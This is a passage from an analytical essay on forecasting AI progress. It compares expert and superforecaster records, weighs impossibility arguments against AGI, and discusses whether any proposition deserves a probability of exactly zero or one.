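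Doubters had been right until then. The Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* had a deadline of July 2025. The median forecast from 73 people was 1%, and the deadline passed without a solution. As late as August 2026, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counted three problems from well-known lists that people had solved with AI that year, including the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, but none was a Millennium Prize Problem.

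OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem the next month. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed in November 2026. People using AI had solved two of the six remaining problems within about 15 months of LEAP's survey.

Neither result counts for LEAP yet, because the Clay Mathematics Institute requires a two-year wait. Both could qualify in late 2028, in time for the 2030 deadline. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's interview with Mayland, the only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture, took seven years to be recognized. At that pace, the 2030 question would resolve as "no" even though AI had solved two of the problems four years earlier.

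This makes it hard to tell how surprised the experts should be. An expert who knew the rule would have realized that a solution had to be published by the end of 2028 to count by the end of 2030. If she expected half of such solutions to be recognized in time, her 20% forecast implied a 40% probability that AI would solve a problem by the end of 2028. An expert who had overlooked the rule would have meant a 20% probability that AI would solve one by the end of 2030.

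One bold prediction turned out nearly right. At the beginning of 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize Problem, which press reports suggested was Navier–Stokes. A competitor produced the solution about 20 months later. Mayland says Hassabis's remark influenced his forecast more than anything else, which helps to explain why Mayland's 40% for 2030 was twice the median.

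### Confident promises that failed

Other bold predictions about AI have failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. He gave no probability but expressed no doubt. By 1985 machines could do very little of that work.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021, and in 2025 American training programs offered more places than ever. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

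Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, so someone could correctly predict that AI would read them well and still be wrong that radiologists would no longer be needed. Hospitals that had followed Hinton's advice would have been short of doctors whether or not he was right about AI's ability to read scans.

Tetlock and Karger quote a December 2024 post in which Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, called it "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Few people believe that it did, and in the spring of 2026 most LEAP experts still expected AGI to be decades away. But Musk specified no test, so nobody can settle whether he was right. In the same post, he put the probability that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at "~100%". That deadline has not arrived, and the "~" makes it unclear whether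 he meant a probability of exactly one.

The mistakes in both directions were mostly about timing. Simon could still be right that machines can do all human work, and the superforecasters who gave a 2.3% chance to an early olympiad gold never denied that AI would eventually win one. Forecasters may be far too confident about when a capability will arrive, whether they are sure that it is possible or sure that it is difficult.

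### When forecasters were close, or too optimistic

Although participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated some technologies, they overestimated progress on two that might help with climate change. Superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million, so the forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60.

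Because superforecasters were not pessimistic about all new technology, raising all their probabilities to correct for bias would have made their climate forecasts even worse. Correcting only their AI forecasts would be safer, though even there the bias may not last.

Other forecasters predicted AI progress well over a shorter period. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. Most were fairly new to AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group, compared their median forecasts of five test scores with the actual scores. The starting scores below include those of OpenAI's o3 model where the survey gave them.

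| Test | Starting score | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the medians were almost exactly right, two were too low, and one was too high. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so we can't tell from these results which group is right about the long run.

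The same people did worse on the effects of AI outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

These forecasts are good evidence that people can predict AI progress a year ahead, at least on tests with a steady record of improvement. They provide little evidence about the reliability of 0% or 100% forecasts, because predicting a median test score doesn't involve calling any outcome impossible or certain.

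### How much does a surprise prove?

An event with a 2.3% probability should happen about once in 43 tries. If the tournament had asked 38 independent questions about events with this probability, there would have been a 59% chance of at least one happening. So the olympiad result alone doesn't show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, though it would have refuted a forecast of exactly zero.

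Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence than one. If we treat each group as a single forecaster and assume that the four AI results were independent, we can multiply the probabilities. The chance of all four results is then about 1 in 32,000 according to the superforecasters and 1 in 500 according to the experts. The likelihood ratio of about 65 would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

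But the results weren't independent, because better language models improved all four. If any progress fast enough to produce an olympiad gold by 2025 would also have produced the other three results, then the probability of all four is the probability of the gold, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The likelihood ratio then falls to less than 4. The true ratio is probably somewhere in between, so the results favor the experts, but by much less than four independent successes would.

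Steinhardt's results and Todd's more recent comparison of experts and superforecasters support the same conclusion. But all this evidence comes from a few years in which one kind of AI improved very quickly. Someone studying AI forecasts in 1985 would have concluded that experts were too optimistic.

Lists of famous mistakes are much weaker evidence, because people choose the examples after the fact and leave out the thousands of dull predictions that something would not happen, most of which were right. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

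Such lists can also make a cautious statement look like a failed forecast. After the 2025 olympiad, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "clearly on the horizon" and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison 2025). An AI-assisted proof appeared sixteen months later, so a list of failed forecasts could easily include his comment. But Litt had denied only that a proof was clearly coming, and he added that AI might soon overcome some or all of the obstacles he listed. Someone who gave such a proof a 20% probability could have said the same thing.

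Memory makes the problem worse. According to Collins, many of Tetlock's experts later claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. They were also slow to learn from surprises. Tetlock calculated that experts who drew on many different ideas, whom he called foxes, changed their probabilities by about 59% of the amount Bayes' theorem required, while those who relied on one big idea, his hedgehogs, changed theirs by only 19%. Writing down a probability makes it possible to check what a person believed and how much they should have changed their mind.

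The next large test is due in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions resolve. One is whether Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%. If he does say so, the result will favor the experts by another 9 to 1, though much of that evidence will overlap with the evidence from the olympiad and the three language tests. If he doesn't, the result will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought that outcome the most likely.

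## Can a proof of impossibility justify a probability of zero?

Forecasters' past records matter less to someone who has a proof of impossibility. The best candidate for a capability that no AI system will ever have is deciding, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing ruled this out with a proof in 1936.

Suppose a program H could always determine correctly whether any given program eventually stops or runs forever. A programmer could then write another program, D, that runs H on D's own code. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist. The argument doesn't depend on how H works or how fast it runs, so it covers every AI system that runs on an ordinary computer.

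But few forecasts about AI concern anything like H. Suppose a forecasting question is whether AI systems will be able by 2030 to tell whether programs stop, and the organizers plan to test this on 1,000 programs from real software. Turing's theorem allows a tool that is right about all 1,000, as long as it sometimes fails or answers "don't know" on other programs. Programmers already use tools that prove many particular programs stop. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. On a machine with a fixed amount, a program that never stops must eventually return to an earlier state, so a bigger machine with enough time can always detect this. Someone could therefore give H a probability of practically zero and still give the question 95%.

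The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) collects many results of this kind. One is the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats any other when their results are averaged over every possible problem. Image recognition still works well because real photographs are nothing like a random draw from all possible arrangements of pixels. The survey's table has the note "definition of superhuman?" next to an entry on the unpredictability of superhuman AI, and most attempts to turn a theorem into a forecast need a similar note about their terms.

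### When the argument may be wrong

Even a proof about the right thing may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for taking this into account. They were writing about catastrophes, such as the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, but the formula applies to any event X and any argument A about its probability:

P(X) = P(X given A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X given A is flawed) × P(A is flawed)

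If a report concludes that X is completely impossible, its readers learn only that P(X given A is sound) is zero. Suppose a forecaster is 95% confident in an argument that AI systems can't do something, and would give the capability a 10% probability if the argument failed. Her credence should be

0 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

or 0.5%. All of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

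The correction can be far larger than the original estimate. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report gives the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening given a flawed report, the overall probability rises to just over one in a million.

Errors in published work are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Many of these errors don't change a paper's conclusion, and mathematicians may be more careful, so these numbers are only a rough guide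 to how often impossibility proofs are wrong.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculations, any of which might be wrong. Someone who is 99% sure of each is only about 97% sure of the whole argument. Turing's calculation takes a few lines, and generations of students have checked it. The remaining doubt is mostly about the theory, in particular whether every physical machine is limited to what Turing's machines can do. Arguments that AGI is impossible are usually weakest in the model, at the step that connects AGI with the subject of the theorem.

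Peer review doesn't always catch a bad step in a proof. In 2025 the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published an article claiming to settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The article claimed that no method for solving SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of conditions, can do much better than trying every combination. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, replied that the proof relies on an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms. In a version of their criticism on the blog Computational Complexity (2025), they called the publication "a complete embarrassment" and urged the journal to withdraw it. The article's authors published a reply.

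A second argument can justify a lower probability if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%, and the forecaster's probability falls from 0.5% to 0.025%. But people who think AGI is impossible often give several arguments that rest on the same premise, and these may all fail if that premise is false.

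### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, makes the same point with an imagined election model that gives the incumbent a better than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. That is the confidence level inside the argument. The level outside it should be lower, because the model may be wrong. Anyone who would bet at those odds is trusting the modellers not to make one serious mistake in a billion elections.

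The obvious objection is that people can choose any value they like for the probability of X if the argument fails. The table shows the credence in X that remains when an argument would, if sound, make X impossible.

| Confidence in the argument | 1% for X if it fails | 10% for X if it fails | 50% for X if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
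| 99.9% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

The formula gives answers ranging from 5% to 1 in 100,000, so two people who disagree about X can both use it and still disagree, though neither gets zero.

Other evidence constrains the probability a forecaster can give X if the argument fails, because that probability should be close to what she would believe if she had never heard the argument. We would have little reason to expect anyone to write H soon even without Turing's proof. But someone who accepts the medians of LEAP's expert panel would give AGI by 2050 a probability of about 40% before considering any impossibility argument.

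Her confidence in the argument should also depend on how plausible its conclusion is. Suppose arguments that look this good are sound 95% of the time, and all her other evidence supports a 60% probability of X. If the argument is sound, X can't happen, so she has to discard the combination in which the argument is sound and X happens anyway. Three combinations remain:

- the argument is sound and X doesn't happen: 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38
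- the argument is flawed and X happens: 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03
- the argument is flawed and X doesn't happen: 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02

These add up to 0.43, so her credence in X should be 0.03/0.43, or about 7%, and her confidence in the argument should fall to 88%. If her other evidence alone supported 99% credence in X, her final credence should be 83%, and she should conclude that the argument is probably flawed. People reason the same way when they see a proof that 1 equals 2 and conclude that it contains a mistake.

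The formula also applies to arguments that AGI is inevitable. Someone who is 95% confident in such an argument, and would give AGI a probability of 40% if the argument were wrong, should give it 97% overall.

### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

The most ambitious recent argument against AGI is a theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues write that they "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* defines an intractable problem as one that takes astronomical computing resources for all but trivially small inputs, so a task can be intractable even if a computer with unlimited time could do it.

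The theorem is about an engineer who tries to build a human-like AI from examples of human behavior. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. She can draw as many examples as she likes, and she has to find a program within a length limit that responds appropriately slightly more often than random guessing would. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

The proof shows that AI-by-Learning is intractable by linking it to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem known to be hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives a source of yes-or-no examples and is promised that either some short program predicts every answer correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. They must find out which is true. Anyone with an efficient method for AI-by-Learning could run it on these examples and test the program it produced. If that program did noticeably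 better than a coin toss, a perfect program would have to exist. An efficient method for AI-by-Learning would therefore also solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which experts believe is impossible.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof depends on requiring a learning method to work on any source of examples that a computer can efficiently sample. An AI developer needs a method that works on human behavior, which is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. Many of the sources covered by the theorem are nothing like human behavior, such as one whose answers come from a cryptographic function designed to be impossible to reverse.

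Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behavior with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to recognize these images is intractable, even though researchers trained a system to do it in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones, which is trivial. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular SAT puzzle unsolvable because SAT is hard in general, when some kinds are easy.

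This reply is convincing, because an argument that would also rule out things people have already done deserves almost no weight as evidence against AGI, even if its mathematics is correct. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is feasible, or that nobody could repair the proof. A repair would need a mathematical definition of human-like behavior and a reason to think that learning methods suited to that behavior also fail, and neither exists yet.

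Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys". Even if they are right, a good enough decoy could still meet LEAP's definition of AGI, which doesn't require human-like cognition.

### Complex systems and Gödel's theorem

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex dynamic system, the brain, and that nobody can make a mathematical model of such a system that runs on a computer. But this rules out AI as capable as humans only if engineers need such a model to build it.

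Weather is also a complex dynamic system. Small errors grow so quickly that meteorologists can't forecast the rain on a particular day two months away, yet their computers can simulate realistic weather for that month. A simulated brain could likewise be intelligent without predicting what any actual person would say. In any case, the developers of today's AI systems train programs on examples and keep those that perform well, rather than simulating brains. The book, which came out a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, includes a chapter on why machines will not master human language. Landgrebe and Smith can say that a chatbot's fluency falls short of mastery, but their conclusion would then be compatible with machines that do most of the work people do with language.

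In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas published an argument that no computer following fixed rules can match a human mathematician. Roger Penrose later developed it in two books. The argument starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of rules for proving statements about arithmetic, if a computer can apply the rules, leaves some true statement unproved. Gödel showed how to construct such a statement, which amounts to "these rules do not prove this statement". Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, even though the rules do not prove it.

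This assumes that the mathematician can know the rules are consistent. Inconsistent rules prove everything, including Gödel's statement, which would then be false. She can prove that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, but so can a computer following the same rules. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this reply in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument. Turing gave another answer in 1947, saying that if we expect a machine to be infallible, "it cannot also be intelligent". Gödel's theorem limits machines that never assert anything false, while people and AI systems both guess, make mistakes and correct them.

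Even if Lucas was right, his argument could at most show that computers will never match human mathematicians at everything, and almost no forecast of AI capabilities is about that. Very few jobs involve proving that a set of axioms is consistent, and AI systems did not need to overcome the limits described by Gödel's theorems to solve the Navier–Stokes problem.

### Forecasts just above zero

Some people reach very low probabilities without a theorem. In a 2023 forum post and paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders arrived at 0.4% by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps. They required AI and robots to do nearly all human work at $25 an hour or less. The premise that did most to lower their answer was that computing would probably stay too expensive, since they gave only a 16% probability to costs falling far enough. The main reply is that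 several of the steps could succeed together, for example if AI systems helped to design cheaper chips. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in their method and would otherwise give such AGI a 20% probability by 2043. Her credence should be

0.9 × 0.004 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.0236

or about 2.4%, six times their estimate.

Bouchard put the probability of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, and adds in the same post that the best estimate might be below 1 in 10,000. Bouchard's main premise is that AI systems learn far too slowly and that making them bigger won't compensate. For example, DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years of the computer game StarCraft II to reach the top league. Bouchard allows a human professional a generous 23 years of practice, which still means the human learned more than 2,500 times faster. Bouchard also argues that there isn't enough electricity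 or data to keep scaling up today's methods.

The main reply is that the forecast covers every method anyone might invent by 2032, while the argument mostly covers the scaling of existing ones. Bouchard accepts that new fundamental ideas could change the conclusion. Suppose AGI in Bouchard's sense would have a 10% probability by 2032 if the argument failed. To put the overall probability below 1 in 10,000, a forecaster would have to be more than 99.9% confident in the argument, including its assumption that nobody will find a much more efficient way to learn in the next six years. AI research isn't predictable enough over six years to support that much confidence.

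To support the post's argument, Bouchard asked in late 2025 why no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. By October 2026, a language model had overturned two of the best-known assumptions in computer science.

### Assumed limits that fell

The assumptions were about how quickly computers can solve two simple problems. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of n places, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. After decades of failed attempts, most researchers assumed that no algorithm could lower either exponent. They then showed that if these two problems are hard, many others must be too.

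*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponent for 3SUM to 1.9992 and the exponent for APSP to 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm and verified the main results in the proof language Lean, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended it. Six weeks later, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different 3SUM algorithm that also beats n², in a solution only about five pages long.

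The practical gain is tiny. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, even if each step takes as long as before. The number of steps would halve only for a list whose length is a 377-digit number. Even so, the hypotheses were false, because they ruled out any reduction in the exponent.

The old evidence for the hypotheses was mainly that clever people had failed to refute them. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch published notes he had written two years earlier on why he believed them. He cited the many people who had worked on the problems without success, and his own opinion. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had also tried similar approaches, using different algebraic identities, and failed.

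Mathematicians had also proved theorems showing that 3SUM needs about n² steps if an algorithm may only test combinations of three of the numbers at a time. Those theorems are still true, because the new algorithm does other things with the numbers. A forecaster who used them to rule out a faster 3SUM algorithm would have made the same mistake as one who uses Turing's theorem to rule out a useful tool for checking whether programs stop.

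Many results that depended on the hypotheses no longer give a reason to think other problems are hard, although the proofs linking the problems remain correct. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, describes the resulting limits on other algorithms as "vacuous". Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem has a similar dependence, because it rests on a result about NP-hardness, and an NP-hard problem is intractable only if P and NP are different.

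Another assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, concerned 3-SAT, a version of SAT in which each condition, or clause, involves at most three variables. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The same month, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it, a day after OpenAI announced its own refutation. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A limit that is false in theory can therefore still be right to assume in practice.

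Other suspected limits turned out to be real. Gasarch notes that one of his four favorite hardness assumptions has now been proved. This is the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate certain problems. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that an Anthropic proof has settled an algebraic relative of P versus NP. The problem concerns the permanent of a table of numbers, a sum much like the determinant but without the minus signs. Computers can find a determinant efficiently, but the proof shows that no reasonably small sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent.

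P versus NP is still open. Lance Fortnow, who wrote the post, explains that the new result doesn't settle it because algorithms limited to addition and multiplication may be much weaker than ordinary ones. He considers a solution "far out of reach for man or machine". Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, and they have better reasons than they had for 3SUM. One is that a fast method for SAT would give fast methods for every problem in NP, including thousands that people have tried to solve. This can justify a high credence that P and NP differ, but not a credence of exactly 1.

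All three refuted limits were conjectures, and their refutation overturned no established theorem. Gasarch's score of one in four isn't a general failure rate, since he wrote because so many of his favorites had just failed. But a forecaster who had given any of the three a probability of exactly one because nobody had found a way around it would have been wrong.

### Does mathematics earn certainty?

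Lindley exempted logical truths from Cromwell's rule, but people have to work out which statements are logical truths, and they make mistakes. Many people would say that 91 is a prime number, for example, but it is 7 × 13. So even a proved theorem may not deserve a credence of exactly one.

Yudkowsky made this point in his 2008 essay *Infinite Certainty*. He argued that being 99.9999% sure of a statement implies that one could make a million equally confident statements and be wrong about once. At one statement every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day, this would take about a year. He concluded that nobody should be infinitely certain even that 2 + 2 = 4.

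His test works well for claims like "91 is prime" but less well for 2 + 2 = 4. Anyone who made a million statements would misspeak now and then, but that is hardly a reason to doubt simple arithmetic. Few people could find a million different statements that they are as sure of. Still, this objection shows only that the right credence may be much closer to one than the test suggests. To justify a credence of exactly one, a person would have to be certain that her own reasoning hadn't failed, and a proof can't establish that its reader has reasoned correctly.

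Computer checking removes much of the doubt, because it makes errors in the calculation very unlikely. Someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one people care about. Szeider compared OpenAI's Lean statement with its announcement and found that the statement correctly expressed the intended result, but with a weaker bound on the running time, which was still enough to refute the hypothesis.

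Doubting a proof is a problem for probability theory because the ordinary rules require certainty about every logical truth. A mathematician who thinks there is a 1% chance that her correct proof contains a fatal error breaks these rules, even though her caution is sensible. The rules describe someone who instantly knows every consequence of her beliefs, which no real person does.

Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a theory for reasoners with limited time in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price, between $0 and $1, is the market's credence in the statement. Every day a slow but reliable process adds newly proved statements to a list. Traders try to profit from patterns in the prices, each using a strategy that a computer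 can carry out efficiently. The prices count as a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Suppose a theorem's price stayed at 90 cents forever. Once the theorem was on the list of proved statements, a trader could buy one share every day and gain 10 cents on each without risk. Her profits would grow without limit, which a logical inductor doesn't allow, so the price must approach $1 over time. By the same reasoning, the price of a statement that the process can disprove must approach zero. If the axioms can neither prove nor disprove a statement, its price settles strictly between zero and $1.

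Prices can also rise before a proof is found. Suppose a simple program generates an endless series of provable statements whose proofs take longer and longer to find. A trader who notices that statements in the series keep turning out true can buy the next ones early, so their prices approach $1 before the proofs are found. Similarly, most mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis long before November 2026 because computers had checked trillions of cases.

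Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can produce such prices, though theirs is far too slow to use. Their theory doesn't specify how soon a particular theorem's price gets close to $1, or require it to be exactly $1 on any given day. Turing's theorem would be worth buying at 99.99 cents. But mathematicians can't derive "no AI system will pass this test by 2030" from axioms, so even a perfect logical inductor would have no proof to drive that statement's price to $1.

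## Are there propositions that deserve exactly zero or one?

Cromwell's rule allows probabilities of zero and one only for statements of logic and mathematics. Philosophers who reject regularity, the principle that anything possible must get a probability above zero, think they should be allowed in more cases. Their examples include your own existence, a dart landing on an exact point, and things you have already observed. If they are right, someone who gives a future AI capability a probability of zero might hope that it is another such case.

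### Four kinds of possibility

Regularity is more or less reasonable depending on what "possible" means. Tang compares four versions, which differ on when a person may have a credence of one in a claim. (The rule for zero follows, because a credence of zero in a claim is a credence of one in its negation.)

- Logical (Abner Shimony): only if the claim is a truth of logic.
- Metaphysical (David Lewis): only if the claim could not have been false.
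- Epistemic (Robert Stalnaker): only if what the person knows rules out its being false.
- Doxastic (Alan Hájek): only if what the person believes rules out its being false.

Hájek formulated the doxastic version but accepts none of the four.

The logical and metaphysical versions are too strict. Your existence is not a necessary truth, since your parents might never have met, so both versions forbid you to be certain that you exist, even though you cannot be wrong about it. Both also imply that an all-knowing God would be irrational to be certain which tests AI systems will pass in 2030.

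The epistemic and doxastic versions are too permissive. Tang's example is the claim that no asteroid collided with Earth in 400 BCE. Many people believe this, and some may know it, but the evidence is hardly conclusive. The doxastic version may not rule out anything, because if being certain of a claim counts as believing it, anyone who is certain automatically obeys the rule.

Tang proposes that a person may have a credence of one in a claim only if reasoning alone shows that she could not have that credence and be wrong. You can be certain that you exist, because you have to exist to be certain of anything. God can be certain of everything. But people can be wrong about asteroids even when they are certain, so they should leave some room for doubt about them.

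The table shows whether each version lets an ordinary person have a credence of one in some example claims.

| Claim | Logical | Metaphysical | Epistemic | Doxastic | Tang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I exist | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Water is H₂O | No | Yes | If she knows it | If she believes it | No |
| No asteroid collided with Earth in 400 BCE | No | No | If she knows it | If she believes it | No |
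| No AI system will pass a certain test by 2030 | No | No | If she knows it | If she believes it | No |

Tang seeks the most plausible version of regularity and does not argue that people must obey it. But a forecaster who wants to be certain that an AI system will fail the test needs one of the two permissive versions. The doxastic version would also let her opponent be certain that a system will pass.

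### Darts and exact instants

Tang admits that his version still has trouble with infinite sets of outcomes. Suppose a dart will land at one of infinitely many equally probable points on a board. If each point had a probability of one in a million, two million of them would have a total probability of 2, which is impossible. Any other positive number leads to the same problem, so each point must have a probability of zero. The dart still lands somewhere, so every throw produces an event that had a probability of zero. The philosopher Matthew Parker notes in *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* that this requires only infinitely many possible positions for the dart, not an infinitely fine tip.

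An exact time can also have probability zero. *On the Cable Guy Paradox* (2006) discusses an example of Hájek's in which a cable guy will arrive at some time between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. He is equally likely to come in the morning and in the afternoon, and the probability that he comes at exactly noon is zero.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability to an AI system first passing some test in the 2030s, spread evenly over the decade. She then gives 3% to each year, about 0.008% to each day and about one in a billion to each second. Her probability for an exact instant can't exceed her probability for any stretch of time containing it, however short, so it must be zero. If an AI system does first pass the test in the 2030s, it will do so at an instant to which she gave probability zero.

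Giving each instant a probability of zero doesn't force her to give the decade zero. There are too many instants to put in a list, even an endless one, and probability theory has no rule for adding up that many probabilities. But the decade has only 3,652 days, so if she gave each day zero, she would have to give the whole decade zero.

People set deadlines in days or years, and no clock could record an exact instant. A question such as "Will an AI system pass by the end of 2030?" has only two possible answers, so neither has to have a probability of zero on the grounds that there are infinitely many possibilities.

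Infinity can cause problems for forecasts without a deadline. Someone might be certain that AGI will arrive eventually but say he has no idea when, and so treat every future day as equally likely. If the future is endless, he must give each day a probability of zero, for the same reason as with the dart. Any deadline is only a finite number of days away, so he must also give zero to AGI arriving by 2100, by 3000 or by any other date, even though he is certain that it will arrive.

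Days can be put in an endless list, and a standard rule called countable additivity does allow people to add up the probabilities of everything on such a list. The forecaster's zeros add up to zero, but he said the total was one. *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity* discusses the same problem for a lottery with one ticket for every whole number. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a lottery makes sense. Bruno de Finetti, who helped found the theory of subjective probability, thought it did. The forecaster can avoid the problem more easily by not treating all days as equally likely. Under a constant yearly rate of arrival, for example, later days are less likely because AGI may already have come.

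These cases also show that a proposition can have a probability of one without being certain. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability of at least one tails is one, but Williamson points out in *Knowledge-First Inferential Evidence* that an endless run of heads is still possible. Tang suggests that Bayesians may need a separate way to represent certainty. A person could then have a credence of one that the dart will miss a particular point without being certain of it, and regularity could apply only to certainty.

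### Can infinitesimals save regularity?

Some defenders of regularity propose using a different number system for probabilities. In the 1960s the mathematician Abraham Robinson showed that the real numbers can be extended to the hyperreals, which include infinitesimals (positive numbers smaller than every positive real number). In 1980 Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed using them as probabilities. Each point on the dartboard could then have an infinitesimal probability, and the probabilities of any finite number of points would never add up to more than one. However, countable additivity would no longer hold in its usual form.

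Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals don't solve the problem. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin once a second forever, and let x be the probability that every toss lands heads. This requires heads on the first toss, which has a probability of one half, and heads on all the others. But "all the others" is also an endless run of tosses, just like the original except that it starts a second later, so its probability should be x too. Therefore

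x = x/2

and x must be exactly zero. A positive infinitesimal won't do, because half of it is smaller than the whole.

Parker found a similar problem on the dartboard. The pattern is an infinite sequence of lines from the center to the edge, each one radian (about 57 degrees) further round than the last. A full turn is 2π radians, and π is irrational, so no two lines coincide. Rotating the pattern by one radian moves each line to where the next one was, which leaves the original pattern without its first line. If the dart has a positive probability of landing on the first line, it must be less likely to hit the rotated pattern than the original. But nothing about the board or the thrower favors one direction over another, so the two patterns should be equally probable.

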